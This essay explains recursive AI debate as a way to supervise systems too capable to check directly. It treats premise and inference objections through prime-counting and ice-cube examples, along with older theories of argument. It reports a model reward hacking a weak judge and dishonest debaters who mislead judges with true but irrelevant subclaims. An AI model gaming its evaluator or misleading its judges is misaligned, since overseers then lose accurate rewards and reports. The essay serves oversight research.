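# Disputing the inference or disputing a premise in recursive AI debate

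## How debaters break a claim into subclaims

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work a human cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one won. In recursive debate, one system defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. Its opponent picks the point where it sees an error, and the two then argue only about that point. They repeat this until they reach something small enough for the judge to check. The error may lie in one of the smaller claims or in the inference from them to the larger one, so the rules have to let the opponent dispute either.

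### Judging work that is too hard to check

Developers train modern AI systems partly by reward. An evaluator scores the system's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the result can only be as good as the evaluator. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, and who therefore has little reason to be careful about anything the layperson will not notice. It also mentions an AI agent that learned the wrong behaviour in a three-dimensional simulation because the behaviour looked right in the flat video the evaluator watched.

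Longer tasks are harder to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The agent makes many choices that its instructions don't mention. For instance, it might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyse only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the finished work directly.

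In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what happens when the evaluator is too weak. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model judging its solutions. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, not for training. After a while, the model began reward hacking. It had learned what the judge would accept, so the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

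Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the judge help from a second system as capable as the first. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving et al. say that only experiments can show where this holds. OpenAI's announcement of the idea, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), likens the debaters to expert witnesses in front of a jury.

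Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the second statement would not have thought about passports, and one who stopped after the third would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. Alice cannot now switch to Hawaii, because a debater who changes the argument admits defeat. The full case for any answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about that move, and a novice can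 count the score at the end.

An opponent helped a weak judge in the 2018 paper, where the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest agent took turns choosing the pixels. Results with language models have been more mixed. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. However, the researchers had to cap the length of the critiques because the critic otherwise won almost every debate by writing more.

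Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Human judges gained more clearly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Their accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, whereas advice from a single AI advocate produced no gain. The debaters in all these experiments argued about a whole answer and never split it into parts to pursue one of them, so the results help show what an opponent adds but can't show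 whether recursion helps.

### From free text to fixed rounds

Researchers added recursion to debate in practice because free-form argument failed. In 2019 the OpenAI team had people play the debaters: two players who understood physics argued in front of a judge who did not. A typical question asked whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. At first the players simply exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. The honest player was supposed to win by pressing on the weakest point of the false argument, but the dishonest player ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or answered with new ones. When one honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the opponent asked what varying density meant and added an unrelated question to gain control of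 the exchange. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes of reading, but even very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the players did not reliably find the right answer.

The researchers fixed the form of the argument. Each round starts with a *claim*, the statement under debate. One player, the defender, offers a few *subclaims* and asserts that together they establish the claim. The subclaims and that assertion make up a *decomposition*. The other player, the challenger, looks for an error and raises an objection, in the simplest case that one particular subclaim is false. If the defender contests the objection, the disputed subclaim becomes the claim of the next round, and the defender must support it with new subclaims. The players no longer debate anything else. The rounds continue until the players reach a *leaf*,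 a question the judge decides directly, either because it is now simple or because the rules allow no further rounds.

The rules Barnes and colleagues actually used were more symmetrical. Both players argued at the same time, each with two to four subclaims in at most 250 characters, and each could object to the other's argument. A player who conceded an objection had to incorporate it into their argument. The judge could treat anything both players agreed on as true, on the assumption that at least one of them was honest.

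Protocols differ on who chooses the branch. In the simplest version, which the example below follows, the challenger does. In their 2019 tests, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest player choose among the contested objections, to make the test harder. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (December 2020), described a random draw to decide which player chooses. But a dishonest player could ask the same question again every time they won the draw, and the debate might never reach a leaf. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano made a player who wants to choose the next branch give up a small part of the score.

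Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. The judge may read the earlier rounds to understand what the final claim means, but does not weigh the two cases against each other. A defender who loses on one small point therefore cannot evade the loss by appealing to the general plausibility of the rest, and a challenger who chooses to dispute a sound subclaim loses even if the original claim is false.

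The verdict then serves as a reward in training. Beth Barnes, one of the main researchers on the project, stressed in an interview with Filan (2021) that winning one debate is evidence for the answer only if the opponent played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. Over many debates, though, the verdicts are meant to teach the system to give answers it can defend. Developers can also train another model to imitate the human judges, so that people don't have to read every transcript. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

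### Following a false count down to one number

Suppose the defender claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. There are actually 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Barnes and colleagues used the same false claim to show how their rules work. Here the debate continues until only one number is left.

The defender splits the range in two and offers the subclaims "there are 5 primes up to 10" and "there are 4 primes from 11 to 20". The second is true, but the first is false because the only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The challenger picks the first. If the defender splits that range again and its counts still add up to five, at least one of them must be too high.

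| Round | Claim | Subclaims the defender offers | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 5 up to 10 (false); 4 from 11 to 20 (true) | 5 up to 10 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 3 up to 5 (true); 2 from 6 to 10 (false) | 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 1 from 6 to 8 (true); 1 from 9 to 10 (false) | 1 from 9 to 10 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime (false); 10 is not prime (true) | 9 is prime |
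| Leaf | 9 is prime | none | the judge decides |

The judge notes that 9 is 3 times 3, so the challenger wins the debate about all twenty numbers. If the challenger had instead attacked the true subclaim about 11 to 20 in the first round, the defender could have supported it honestly at every level and won. The defender could also have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming 4 primes up to 10 and 5 from 11 to 20. The challenger would then have gone down the other side of the tree and ended at a different false leaf.

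If the subclaims establish the claim and the claim is false, at least one subclaim is false. The challenger picks that one, it becomes the new claim, and the same reasoning applies. A false claim at the top therefore leads, round by round, to a false leaf. When an honest defender claims 8 primes and splits them into 4 and 4, both subclaims are true, and so are the subclaims below them, so every path ends at a true leaf. The method depends on the challenger recognising which subclaim is false and the judge deciding the leaf correctly.

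The method is attractive because the judge has to see very little of the tree. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about twenty rounds. More generally, if every claim splits into *q* subclaims and the debate lasts *d* rounds, the full tree has *q* to the power *d* leaves. With three subclaims and ten rounds, the judge examines one leaf out of 59,049.

Irving and colleagues introduced the prime-counting game in 2018 to save the judge work in this way. In their version, Alice states the number of primes up to some large number and the number in the lower half of the range, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues also proved a result about idealised debates, in which the judge is an algorithm with limited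 time and the debaters have unlimited ability. A judge who checks a single system's answer can handle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit.

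All of this depends on the subclaims establishing the claim. In the example about primes, they do. The ranges from 1 to 10 and from 11 to 20 cover every number up to 20 exactly once, and 5 and 4 make 9, so nobody can accept both subclaims and reject the claim.

Arguments in ordinary language rarely come with such a guarantee. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a pull request, a proposed change to software. The reviewing debater says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding debater traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a software library, and denies that the library behaves as the trace assumes. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version.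 The judge looks up the version and picks a winner without reading the code.

That one fact can decide the dispute only if the steps above it hold. The documentation has to show how the library behaves, that behaviour has to justify that line of the trace, and the trace has to show that the function returns the right value. No sum guarantees these steps, and a challenger who doubts one has to dispute the step itself, which is a different objection from calling a subclaim false.

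## Two ways to reject an argument

A challenger can reject a decomposition in two ways. In a *premise objection*, the challenger says that a particular subclaim is false. In an *inference objection*, the challenger says that the subclaims, even if all true, do not together establish the claim. The challenger is then disputing the *inference step*, the move from the subclaims to the claim.

### What the challenger grants and has to show

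A challenger who makes a premise objection names one subclaim and, for the time being, accepts the other subclaims and the inference from the subclaims to the claim. The challenger must then show that the named subclaim is false. The challenger in the earlier example made a premise objection by denying that there are 5 primes up to 10.

A challenger who makes an inference objection accepts every subclaim for the sake of argument, even doubtful ones. The challenger must show that all the subclaims could be true while the claim is false. A decomposition with this defect is an *invalid decomposition*. The challenger does not have to prove that the claim is actually false.

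Suppose the defender again claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, but now offers the subclaims "there are 5 primes up to 11" and "there are 4 primes from 11 to 20". Both subclaims are true. The primes up to 11 are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and the primes from 11 to 20 are 11, 13, 17 and 19. The two counts add up to 9, but there are only 8 primes up to 20. Both ranges contain 11, so the sum counts it twice.

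A premise objection fails here whichever subclaim the challenger picks, because the defender can honestly support both, down to the individual numbers. Only the inference objection is correct, and the challenger can make it by pointing to 11. The earlier decomposition differed by a single number. Its first range ended at 10 and its second began at 11, but the defender had miscounted the first, so only the premise objection was correct.

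The challenger could also just say "there are only 8 primes up to 20". That is true in both cases, so a subclaim or the inference step must be wrong, but the challenger hasn't said which. The denial is also useless for recursion, because the next round would be about the same claim and the judge would be no closer to a question small enough to check.

Barnes and Christiano looked for the same two faults when they drew the arguments from their physics debates as trees of questions. They counted an argument as flawed if an answer did not follow from the answers below it, or if one of those lower answers was clearly worse than the honest one.

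### The same distinction in older theories of argument

John of St. Thomas, a seventeenth-century theologian, explained to beginners the fixed replies that scholastic disputants gave to objections. A blog reprinted the passage as *The Art of Scholastic Disputation* (2014). One disputant presents a syllogism, which has two premises and a conclusion joined by "therefore". The respondent repeats it in full, using the time to think, and then answers each premise in turn, saying "I grant the major" or "I deny the major" for the first and likewise for the second. Finally, the respondent grants or denies the *consequence*, John's word for the link that "therefore" expresses.

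John distinguishes the *consequence*, which is the link between the premises and the conclusion, from the *consequent*, which is the conclusion. A respondent who has granted both premises can reject the conclusion only by rejecting the link, so John tells beginners to say "I deny the consequence" and never "I deny the consequent". A scholastic respondent did not have to give reasons for a denial unless the opponent asked for them, because the whole burden of proof lay with the person arguing. A challenger in recursive debate takes a greater risk, because the challenger loses if the defender can support whatever was denied.

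For John, a consequence is either valid or invalid. Much ordinary reasoning is invalid by that standard but still good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's example that a person to whom something looks red may presume that it is red, unless they learn that conditions are abnormal. John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) calls such a reason a *prima facie* reason. It creates a presumption that further information can defeat, whereas a conclusive reason logically entails its conclusion.

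Pollock describes two kinds of defeating information. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an *undercutting defeater* attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. For example, if an object is lit by red lights, which can make things look red when they are not, its looking red no longer supports the conclusion that it is red. But the lights are no reason to think it is some other colour, since red things look red under red lights too. Pollock holds that these two kinds of defeater are enough to describe all defeat, because large blocks of reasoning can be reconstructed using only these.

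Pollock does not treat denying a premise as a third kind of defeater. An inferred premise is the conclusion of an earlier step, so a reason to deny it rebuts that step and defeats everything that depends on it. Recursive debate treats a disputed subclaim the same way.

ASPIC+, a general framework for building formal logics of argument, has a separate name for attacks on premises. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken distinguish *strict* rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from *defeasible* rules, whose premises only create a presumption. In their example of the possible attacks, we believe that John was in Holland Park one morning and conclude that he was in London. Jan then tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Jan's report is an *undermining* attack because it contradicts our premise. We answer that we saw John while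 jogging in the park. John's presence there is now a conclusion we have inferred from what we saw, so Jan's report becomes a *rebutting* attack on that conclusion. We then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This is an *undercutting* attack, because it removes our reason to believe Jan without showing that John was not in Amsterdam.

In ASPIC+, an undermining or rebutting attack fails if the part of the argument it contradicts is stronger than the attack, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength. So the person who tells us about Jan's friendship doesn't need better evidence than Jan has about where John was.

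In ASPIC+, nobody can undercut a strict step or rebut its conclusion, so someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject something it rests on. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) turns this into a procedure for a related framework. Suppose several arguments jointly support a conclusion by a strict rule, and a counterargument defeats the conclusion. If all but one of the supporting arguments are acceptable, and none of the acceptable ones is weaker than the remaining one, the procedure rejects the remaining one.

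The double-counted prime does not fit any of these attack types. The defender presents the sum as a proof, so it isn't a presumption that new information could undercut. The proof is also invalid, so no sound strict rule permits it. The argument would never arise in ASPIC+, where the user chooses the rules beforehand and arguments can contain only steps that those rules allow. But debaters who write in ordinary language can assert any step, so an inference objection has to cover both undercutting and the complaint that a supposed proof is invalid.

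The word "rebuttal" also has different meanings in these literatures. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a large language model to find the arguments in a text and draw them as graphs. It uses "rebuttal" for a direct challenge to any component of an argument, whether a premise or a conclusion. Its example argument is "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained", and it counts the reply "The lawn isn't wet at all" as a rebuttal. The paper cites Pollock for the distinction between rebuttal and undercut, but a rebutting defeater in Pollock's sense would be a reason to think that it did not rain. The paper agrees with Pollock about undercuts, and its example of one is that the sprinkler ran overnight.

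| Reply to "the lawn is wet, so it rained" | In recursive debate | Pollock | Modgil and Prakken | Pirozelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawn isn't wet | premise objection | no separate kind | undermining | rebuttal |
| The sprinkler ran overnight | inference objection | undercutting | undercutting | undercut |
| The rain gauge is empty, so it did not rain | neither; denies the claim | rebutting | rebutting | rebuttal |

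Authors who use "rebuttal" only for attacks on conclusions still disagree about which conclusions can be attacked. Cramer and Friese distinguish *restricted* rebuttals, which can target only the conclusions of defeasible rules, from *unrestricted* rebuttals, which can also target the conclusion of a strict rule if the argument contains at least one defeasible step.

### Arguments that are hard to classify

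Many arguments leave a premise out. John of St. Thomas gives an example of such an argument, called an *enthymeme*: a life of pleasure is opposed to virtue, therefore nobody ought to embrace it. The missing premise is that nobody ought to embrace what is opposed to virtue. A respondent who rejects that premise has to deny the consequence while the premise is unstated. Once the arguer states it, the respondent can deny the premise and accept the consequence. The disagreement is the same in both cases, but the correct objection depends on what the arguer wrote down. John of St. Thomas advises arguers to use the short form sometimes, both because it is brief and because it shows less of the inference, which makes the respondent's task harder.

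Pirozelli and colleagues note that people leave premises out because they consider them common knowledge, but also because they don't want them examined. Their software can prompt the language model to supply the missing premises of each inference, though this sometimes adds trivial ones. There is no obvious point at which to stop adding premises. For example, the argument that it rained because the lawn is wet assumes that nobody watered the lawn, that no pipe burst, that the moisture isn't dew, and so on.

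The simplest convention for a debate is to take the decomposition as written. If the stated subclaims are not enough to support the claim, the challenger objects to the inference. A defender who relied on an unstated assumption must then state it, and the challenger can dispute it like any other subclaim. In the software dispute described earlier, the coder cited a library's documentation without saying that the live system ran the documented version. The reviewer objected to the inference by replying that the system ran a different version. He or she accepted what the documentation said but denied that it settled how the live system behaved.

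Evidence that makes a claim likely without guaranteeing it causes a different problem. A wet lawn is good evidence of rain, but something else could have wet it. If subclaims had to guarantee the claim, every argument from such evidence would be an invalid decomposition, and a challenger could defeat any witness by pointing out that witnesses sometimes lie. The debaters therefore need a standard for what establishes a claim, perhaps proof in arithmetic and high probability elsewhere. The challenger then has to show that the subclaims leave the claim less probable than the standard requires. A challenger who grants the subclaims can still bring in other facts to show this. Pointing out that sprinklers exist would not be enough, but saying that the sprinkler ran overnight might be, and that is a new factual statement the defender can dispute.

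Modgil and Prakken sort such challenges for one common pattern of argument, taken from the philosopher Douglas Walton. In this pattern, a person who is in a position to know whether something is true asserts that it is, and the conclusion is that it is true. Walton lists three questions to ask about any such argument: whether the person really was in a position to know, whether they really made the assertion, and whether they are honest. Modgil and Prakken treat the first two questions as leading to attacks on the premises and the third as leading to an undercutting attack. If Walton had listed honesty among the premises, the third question would also lead to an attack on a premise.

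Debaters can also make the likelihood part of the answer. Barnes and Christiano let them state probabilities, and saw that this required different scoring. If the honest probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who just picks the better answer will prefer the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score the accuracy of the probabilities and train the debaters to maximise their average score. The debaters can then argue about how strongly the evidence supports a claim by arguing about its probability.

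Some arguments have both a false premise and an invalid inference. Suppose the defender claims there are 10 primes up to 20, and supports this with "6 primes up to 11" and "4 primes from 11 to 20". The first count is one too high, and the ranges overlap at 11. The challenger needs only one of these objections. John of St. Thomas thought it safer to deny a false premise than to let it pass, unless the inference was certainly invalid. This is sensible advice for a recursive debate, where the choice of objection decides what the rest of the debate is about. In this example the inference is certainly invalid, and the challenger can show it in one sentence by pointing out that both ranges include 11, while locating the miscount might take several more rounds.

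Faults can also cancel out. If the defender says that there are 4 primes up to 11 and 4 from 11 to 20, the first count is one too low, but both ranges include 11, which adds one back, so the total of 8 is correct. A bad argument can even have true subclaims and a true conclusion. Suppose the defender says that there are 4 primes up to 10, and that because the range from 11 to 20 is just as long as the range from 1 to 10, there are 8 primes up to 20. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would give 12 primes up to 30, and there are only 10. An inference objection is correct and the challenger should win, but the win is evidence only against the argument, not about whether there are 8 primes up to 20.

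This last case shows that the test for an invalid decomposition needs care in mathematics. A decomposition fails the test if its subclaims could be true while the claim is false, but a true statement about primes could not have been false. Taken literally, the test would therefore pass any argument for a true theorem. A better version sets aside knowledge of which numbers are prime. Suppose someone has marked some of the numbers from 1 to 20, and the debaters know only the subclaims about the marks. The number of marks from 1 to 10 plus the number from 11 to 20 always equals the total. If the first range is extended to 11 while the second still starts there, the sum is one too high whenever 11 is marked. The lengths of the ranges don't determine how many marks they contain.

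### Writing the inference down as a premise

The defender of the double count could add a third subclaim, "if there are 5 primes up to 11 and 4 primes from 11 to 20, then there are 9 primes up to 20". The subclaims now establish the claim, because anyone who accepts all three has to accept the total of 9. The fault has moved from the inference to the new subclaim, which is false, so the challenger can dispute it as a premise.

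In an example from formal logic, Barnes and Christiano write the inference as a subclaim. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some other statement A and offers two subclaims, "A" and "A implies F". The old disputation manuals also come close to treating disputing the inference and disputing a premise as the same objection. Isaac Watts, an eighteenth-century English logician, advised a respondent who meets a false "if" statement to "deny the consequence", the phrase John of St. Thomas used for rejecting an inference.

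Stating the disputed inference as a subclaim is useful because a later round can then take it as the claim to debate. The new subclaim answers the *entailment question*, which is whether the claim follows from the other subclaims. A protocol that allows only premise objections can then handle a bad inference, as long as the defender has to include this subclaim.

Whether the conversion preserves the objection depends on what "if" means. In elementary logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. This meaning works for the example from Barnes and Christiano. F is false, so exactly one of the two subclaims is false. If A is true, the false one is "A implies F", and otherwise it is A. The same meaning doesn't work for the argument from ranges of equal length. There are 8 primes up to 20, so "if there are 4 primes up to 10 and the ranges are equally long, then there are 8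 primes up to 20" is true, and a premise objection against it fails even though the inference is bad. To win, the challenger would have to show that the claim is false, which an inference objection never required. To preserve the objection, the added subclaim must be that the claim *follows* from the others, in the sense of the test with marked numbers. Pollock's account of undercutting also uses a stronger conditional, in which the red lights are a reason to doubt that the object would look red only if it were red.

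Reasons that only create a presumption are harder to convert. Modgil and Prakken consider replacing every undercutting attack with an attack on a premise. For example, one could treat the step from Jan's testimony to John's whereabouts as deductive, add the premise that witnesses normally speak the truth, and attack that premise. This is workable in ASPIC+, which can run on strict rules alone, leaving undermining as the only kind of attack. Modgil and Prakken report that systems built this way match earlier ones based on classical logic.

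An arguer who turns an inference into a classical "if" premise also accepts an inference in the other direction, which can be a bad one. For example, "if someone is a man, he has no beard" is equivalent to "if someone has a beard, that person is not a man". Take 100 men, 20 of them bearded, and 100 women without beards. Being a man is decent evidence of having no beard, since 80% of the men have none, but having a beard is no evidence of not being a man, since everyone with a beard is a man. Yet both "if" statements are true of the same 180 people out of 200, because only the 20 bearded men are exceptions to either.

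Modgil and Prakken describe a similar effect in a standard puzzle about a penguin called Tweety. Birds normally fly, penguins normally don't, and someone has observed that Tweety is a penguin. If these are written as classical premises with added assumptions of normality, a reasoner can assume that Tweety is a normal bird, conclude that Tweety is not a penguin, and reject the observation. To block this argument, the reasoner has to rank the assumptions, and critics find the ranking arbitrary. With defeasible rules, the argument against the observation cannot be built. Modgil and Prakken also see some merit in a formal theory that reflects how people argue, including how they jump to conclusions they may later have to withdraw.

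None of this affects the dispute about the double count. The challenger still has to notice that both ranges contain 11, and the judge still has to see why that matters. The longer argument also has its own inference step, from three subclaims to the claim, and demanding another premise for that step would start a regress. A more immediate practical problem is that a defender who hopes nobody will notice the overlap has no reason to write down the third subclaim.

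## Why an objection to the inference must be allowed

If the challenger may dispute only the subclaims that the defender has written down, the defender can win a debate about any false claim by offering true subclaims that don't imply it. The challenger can then dispute only statements that the defender can honestly support.

### Winning with true subclaims

In OpenAI's question about the floating ice cube with an air bubble inside, the correct answer is that the water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the cube weighs as much after melting as before, apart from the air, which weighs almost nothing. Suppose a defender claims that the level rises, and offers these subclaims:

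- Part of the ice sticks out above the water.
- When the cube melts, that part becomes water in the tub.
- Adding water to a tub raises the level if nothing else changes.

All three subclaims are true, but the part of the cube below the surface also takes up less room once it has melted, and the water from the top fills exactly that room. A challenger who understands this can't use it, because it contradicts none of the subclaims. If the challenger disputes the first one, the defender replies that ice floats. The judge remembers what ice cubes look like in a drink and correctly accepts the subclaim, so the defender wins the debate about the water level.

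A cleverer challenger would do no better. If nobody can object to the inference, the defender doesn't need a plausible argument, and "2 is prime" supports the claim about the ice cube as well as any other true statement. The defender also needs to cheat only once. In a ten-round debate, the defender could offer nine sound decompositions, let the challenger follow the error down, and then support the last false claim with true statements. The double-counted prime works the same way. A skilled defender therefore wins whether the claim is true or false, and training on such verdicts would reward true and false claims equally.

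A judge could still catch the gap if the debate stopped in the round where the gap appears. Barnes told Filan that the judge sees the subquestions with their answers and assumes the unchallenged answers are correct. The judge then picks the better of two answers to the main question. The argument about the ice cube might well fail that comparison. But once the debate moves into a subclaim, only the answers about that subclaim count.

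### How OpenAI changed the rules

Barnes and colleagues noticed the problem in 2019, while they were still looking for a workable format. The dishonest player often broke a question down in the wrong way and then made statements that were "individually true" but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest player set the framework with a compelling case and the honest player could only attack it than when the honest player was the one building an argument. The team therefore wanted both players to present their own argument as well as attack the other's.

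This lets the honest player set out a better framework for the problem. But the debate soon narrows to one point, and the honest player needs to be able to make the framework that point. The rules from early 2020 allow this by letting a player object either to a particular claim or to the "overall structure" of the argument. If the opponent contests a structural objection, it can become the subject of the next round like any other objection, and the judge has to decide whether the claim with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

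The challenger could answer the ice cube argument by objecting that the ice below the surface shrinks as it melts. This objection fits easily into the 250 characters each player had for all their objections in a round. The challenger would have been wise not to raise any doubtful objections with it, because in these tests the dishonest player chose which contested objection to pursue.

The prime-counting example in the same document shows when each objection applies. The dishonest player says that there are 2 primes between 5 and 10, and the honest player asks what "between" means. If the range starts after 5, the statement is false, because 7 is the only prime in it, and the honest player would dispute the premise. If the range includes 5, the statement is true but overlaps with the count of primes up to 5, and the honest player would object to the inference instead.

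In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed the problem as "Misleading Implications" and described a different remedy, which adds a question to each argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" A player who thinks the subclaims don't support the opponent's answer can pick this question as the next branch. The defender no longer has to write the inference down, because every argument already includes the question.

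The question is which answer is better, and no longer whether a claim is true, because Barnes and Christiano had found truth too hard to define precisely for sentences such as "the King of France is bald", when France has no king. The team arrived at both remedies by running debates, seeing what went wrong and adjusting the rules, not by a controlled comparison.

Programs that build formal proofs need a similar check, even though nobody is trying to mislead a judge. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When the system can't prove a theorem directly, it proves intermediate claims one at a time. It then checks the assembled proof again, because claims that pass on their own may not combine into a proof of the theorem, sometimes simply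 because of the names used in the file.

*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) uses a language model to split proofs into subclaims in TLA+, a language for specifying how software systems behave. The researchers added a step that tried to prove the negation of each subclaim, but it caught no bad subclaims that the existing checks had missed. Bad decompositions may have already failed because their subclaims did not jointly establish the claim, or the model may have rarely proposed obviously false subclaims. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It is also a much milder test than a debate, because the model was only looking for a proof, while a debater may gain by hiding a gap.

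### Why a correct objection always exists

Let *x* be the claim, *y*₁, …, *y*_q the subclaims, and *E* the statement "if *y*₁, …, *y*_q, then *x*". Li and colleagues describe a classic debate strategy in which the claim is correct if all the supporting subclaims are. That reasoning is safe only when *E* is true.

Suppose *x* is false. If the subclaims and *E* were all true, *x* would have to be true, so at least one of the *q* + 1 statements *y*₁, …, *y*_q, *E* is false. If the challenger may dispute any of them, a correct objection exists for every false claim, whatever decomposition the defender offers. In the ice cube debate, the false statement among the four is *E*.

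The same holds in every later round, since each new set of subclaims has its own *E*. A challenger who always picks a false statement will therefore reach a false leaf, even if the defender offers an invalid decomposition along the way.

The challenger cannot learn from the proof which statement is false. Suppose the challenger guesses in each of ten rounds, choosing among three subclaims and *E*, only one of which is false. The chance of reaching a false leaf is one in 4 to the power 10, or about one in a million. Without *E*, and with one of the subclaims always false, it would be one in 59,049. Adding *E* makes guessing less likely to succeed, so the method depends on a challenger who knows which statement is false. Barnes told Filan that a judge who chose the branches would be guessing every time, while the debaters know which mistake is real. In some arguments, though, neither debater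 can find the flaw.

The challenger must also be able to explain the error to the judge. The online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* separately assumes that if an argument is bad, some explanation of why it is bad will convince a person. It argues that it is hard to say what an argument with an indescribable flaw would be, but acknowledges that good arguments may have misleading rebuttals that convince the judge at first. The proof about *q* + 1 statements guarantees only that one of them is false, and a judge who doesn't understand floating objects may still side with the defender on *E*.

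### Two readings of the entailment question

The proof depends on what "if" means in *E*. On the *material* reading, the one from elementary logic, *E* is false only when the subclaims are all true and the claim is false. On the *grounds* reading, *E* means that the subclaims are sufficient grounds for someone who did not already know the answer to accept the claim.

The proof works on the material reading by definition. On the grounds reading, it works only if sufficient grounds never lead from true subclaims to a false claim. If a wet lawn still counted as sufficient grounds for rain after the sprinkler had run overnight, both the subclaim and *E* could be true while the claim was false, and the challenger would have no correct objection. The grounds must therefore remain sufficient whatever further facts the challenger brings. Under a looser standard, errors would also accumulate over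 many rounds. If each of ten steps independently holds with 95% probability, all ten hold only about 60% of the time.

The two readings lead to different results when a defender has a true claim and a bad argument, as with the ranges of equal length. Suppose the defender correctly says that the water level stays the same, and offers the subclaims "ice is frozen water" and "the tub is not leaking". Both are true, but they leave open whether the level rises, falls or stays the same. *E* is true on the material reading because the claim is true, so no objection is correct and the defender should win. *E* is false on the grounds reading, so the challenger should win even though the defender's answer is right.

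The table lists the correct objections on each reading.

| Claim | Subclaims | Material reading | Grounds reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | All true | Inference | Inference |
| False | One false, but sufficient if all were true | Premise | Premise |
| False | One false, and irrelevant to the claim | Premise | Premise or inference |
| True | All true, but irrelevant | None | Inference |
| True | All true and sufficient | None | None |

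Under the material reading, a true claim never loses because its support is irrelevant, but the debate can make no progress. When the subclaims are obviously true, *E* is true exactly when the claim is, so debating *E* means debating the claim again. A defender of a false claim could offer true but irrelevant subclaims in every round until the rounds run out. The judge would then face essentially the original question, which was too hard to judge.

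The grounds reading prevents this, because a judge who knows no physics can see that knowing the tub isn't leaking doesn't settle what melting ice does to the water level. It is the more useful reading for recursion. However, developers who train on such verdicts reward answers that the debater can support and penalise some true answers that the debater can't support.

An honest debater needs an argument that a person can check, as well as a true answer. In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah says debate requires what he calls the weak version of the *factored cognition* hypothesis. For every question with a correct answer, there must be a tree of subquestions that leads to that answer. A person must be able to check the answer at every leaf, and to check every answer higher up, assuming the answers below it are correct. The person must also never accept a wrong answer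 when the answers below it are right.

The last condition protects the judge against invalid decompositions. Under the grounds reading, an honest defender has to satisfy the other conditions. The strong version of the hypothesis requires people to find the decomposition themselves, whereas debate leaves this to the debaters. A debater who knows the right answer but can't find a decomposition that meets the conditions may lose.

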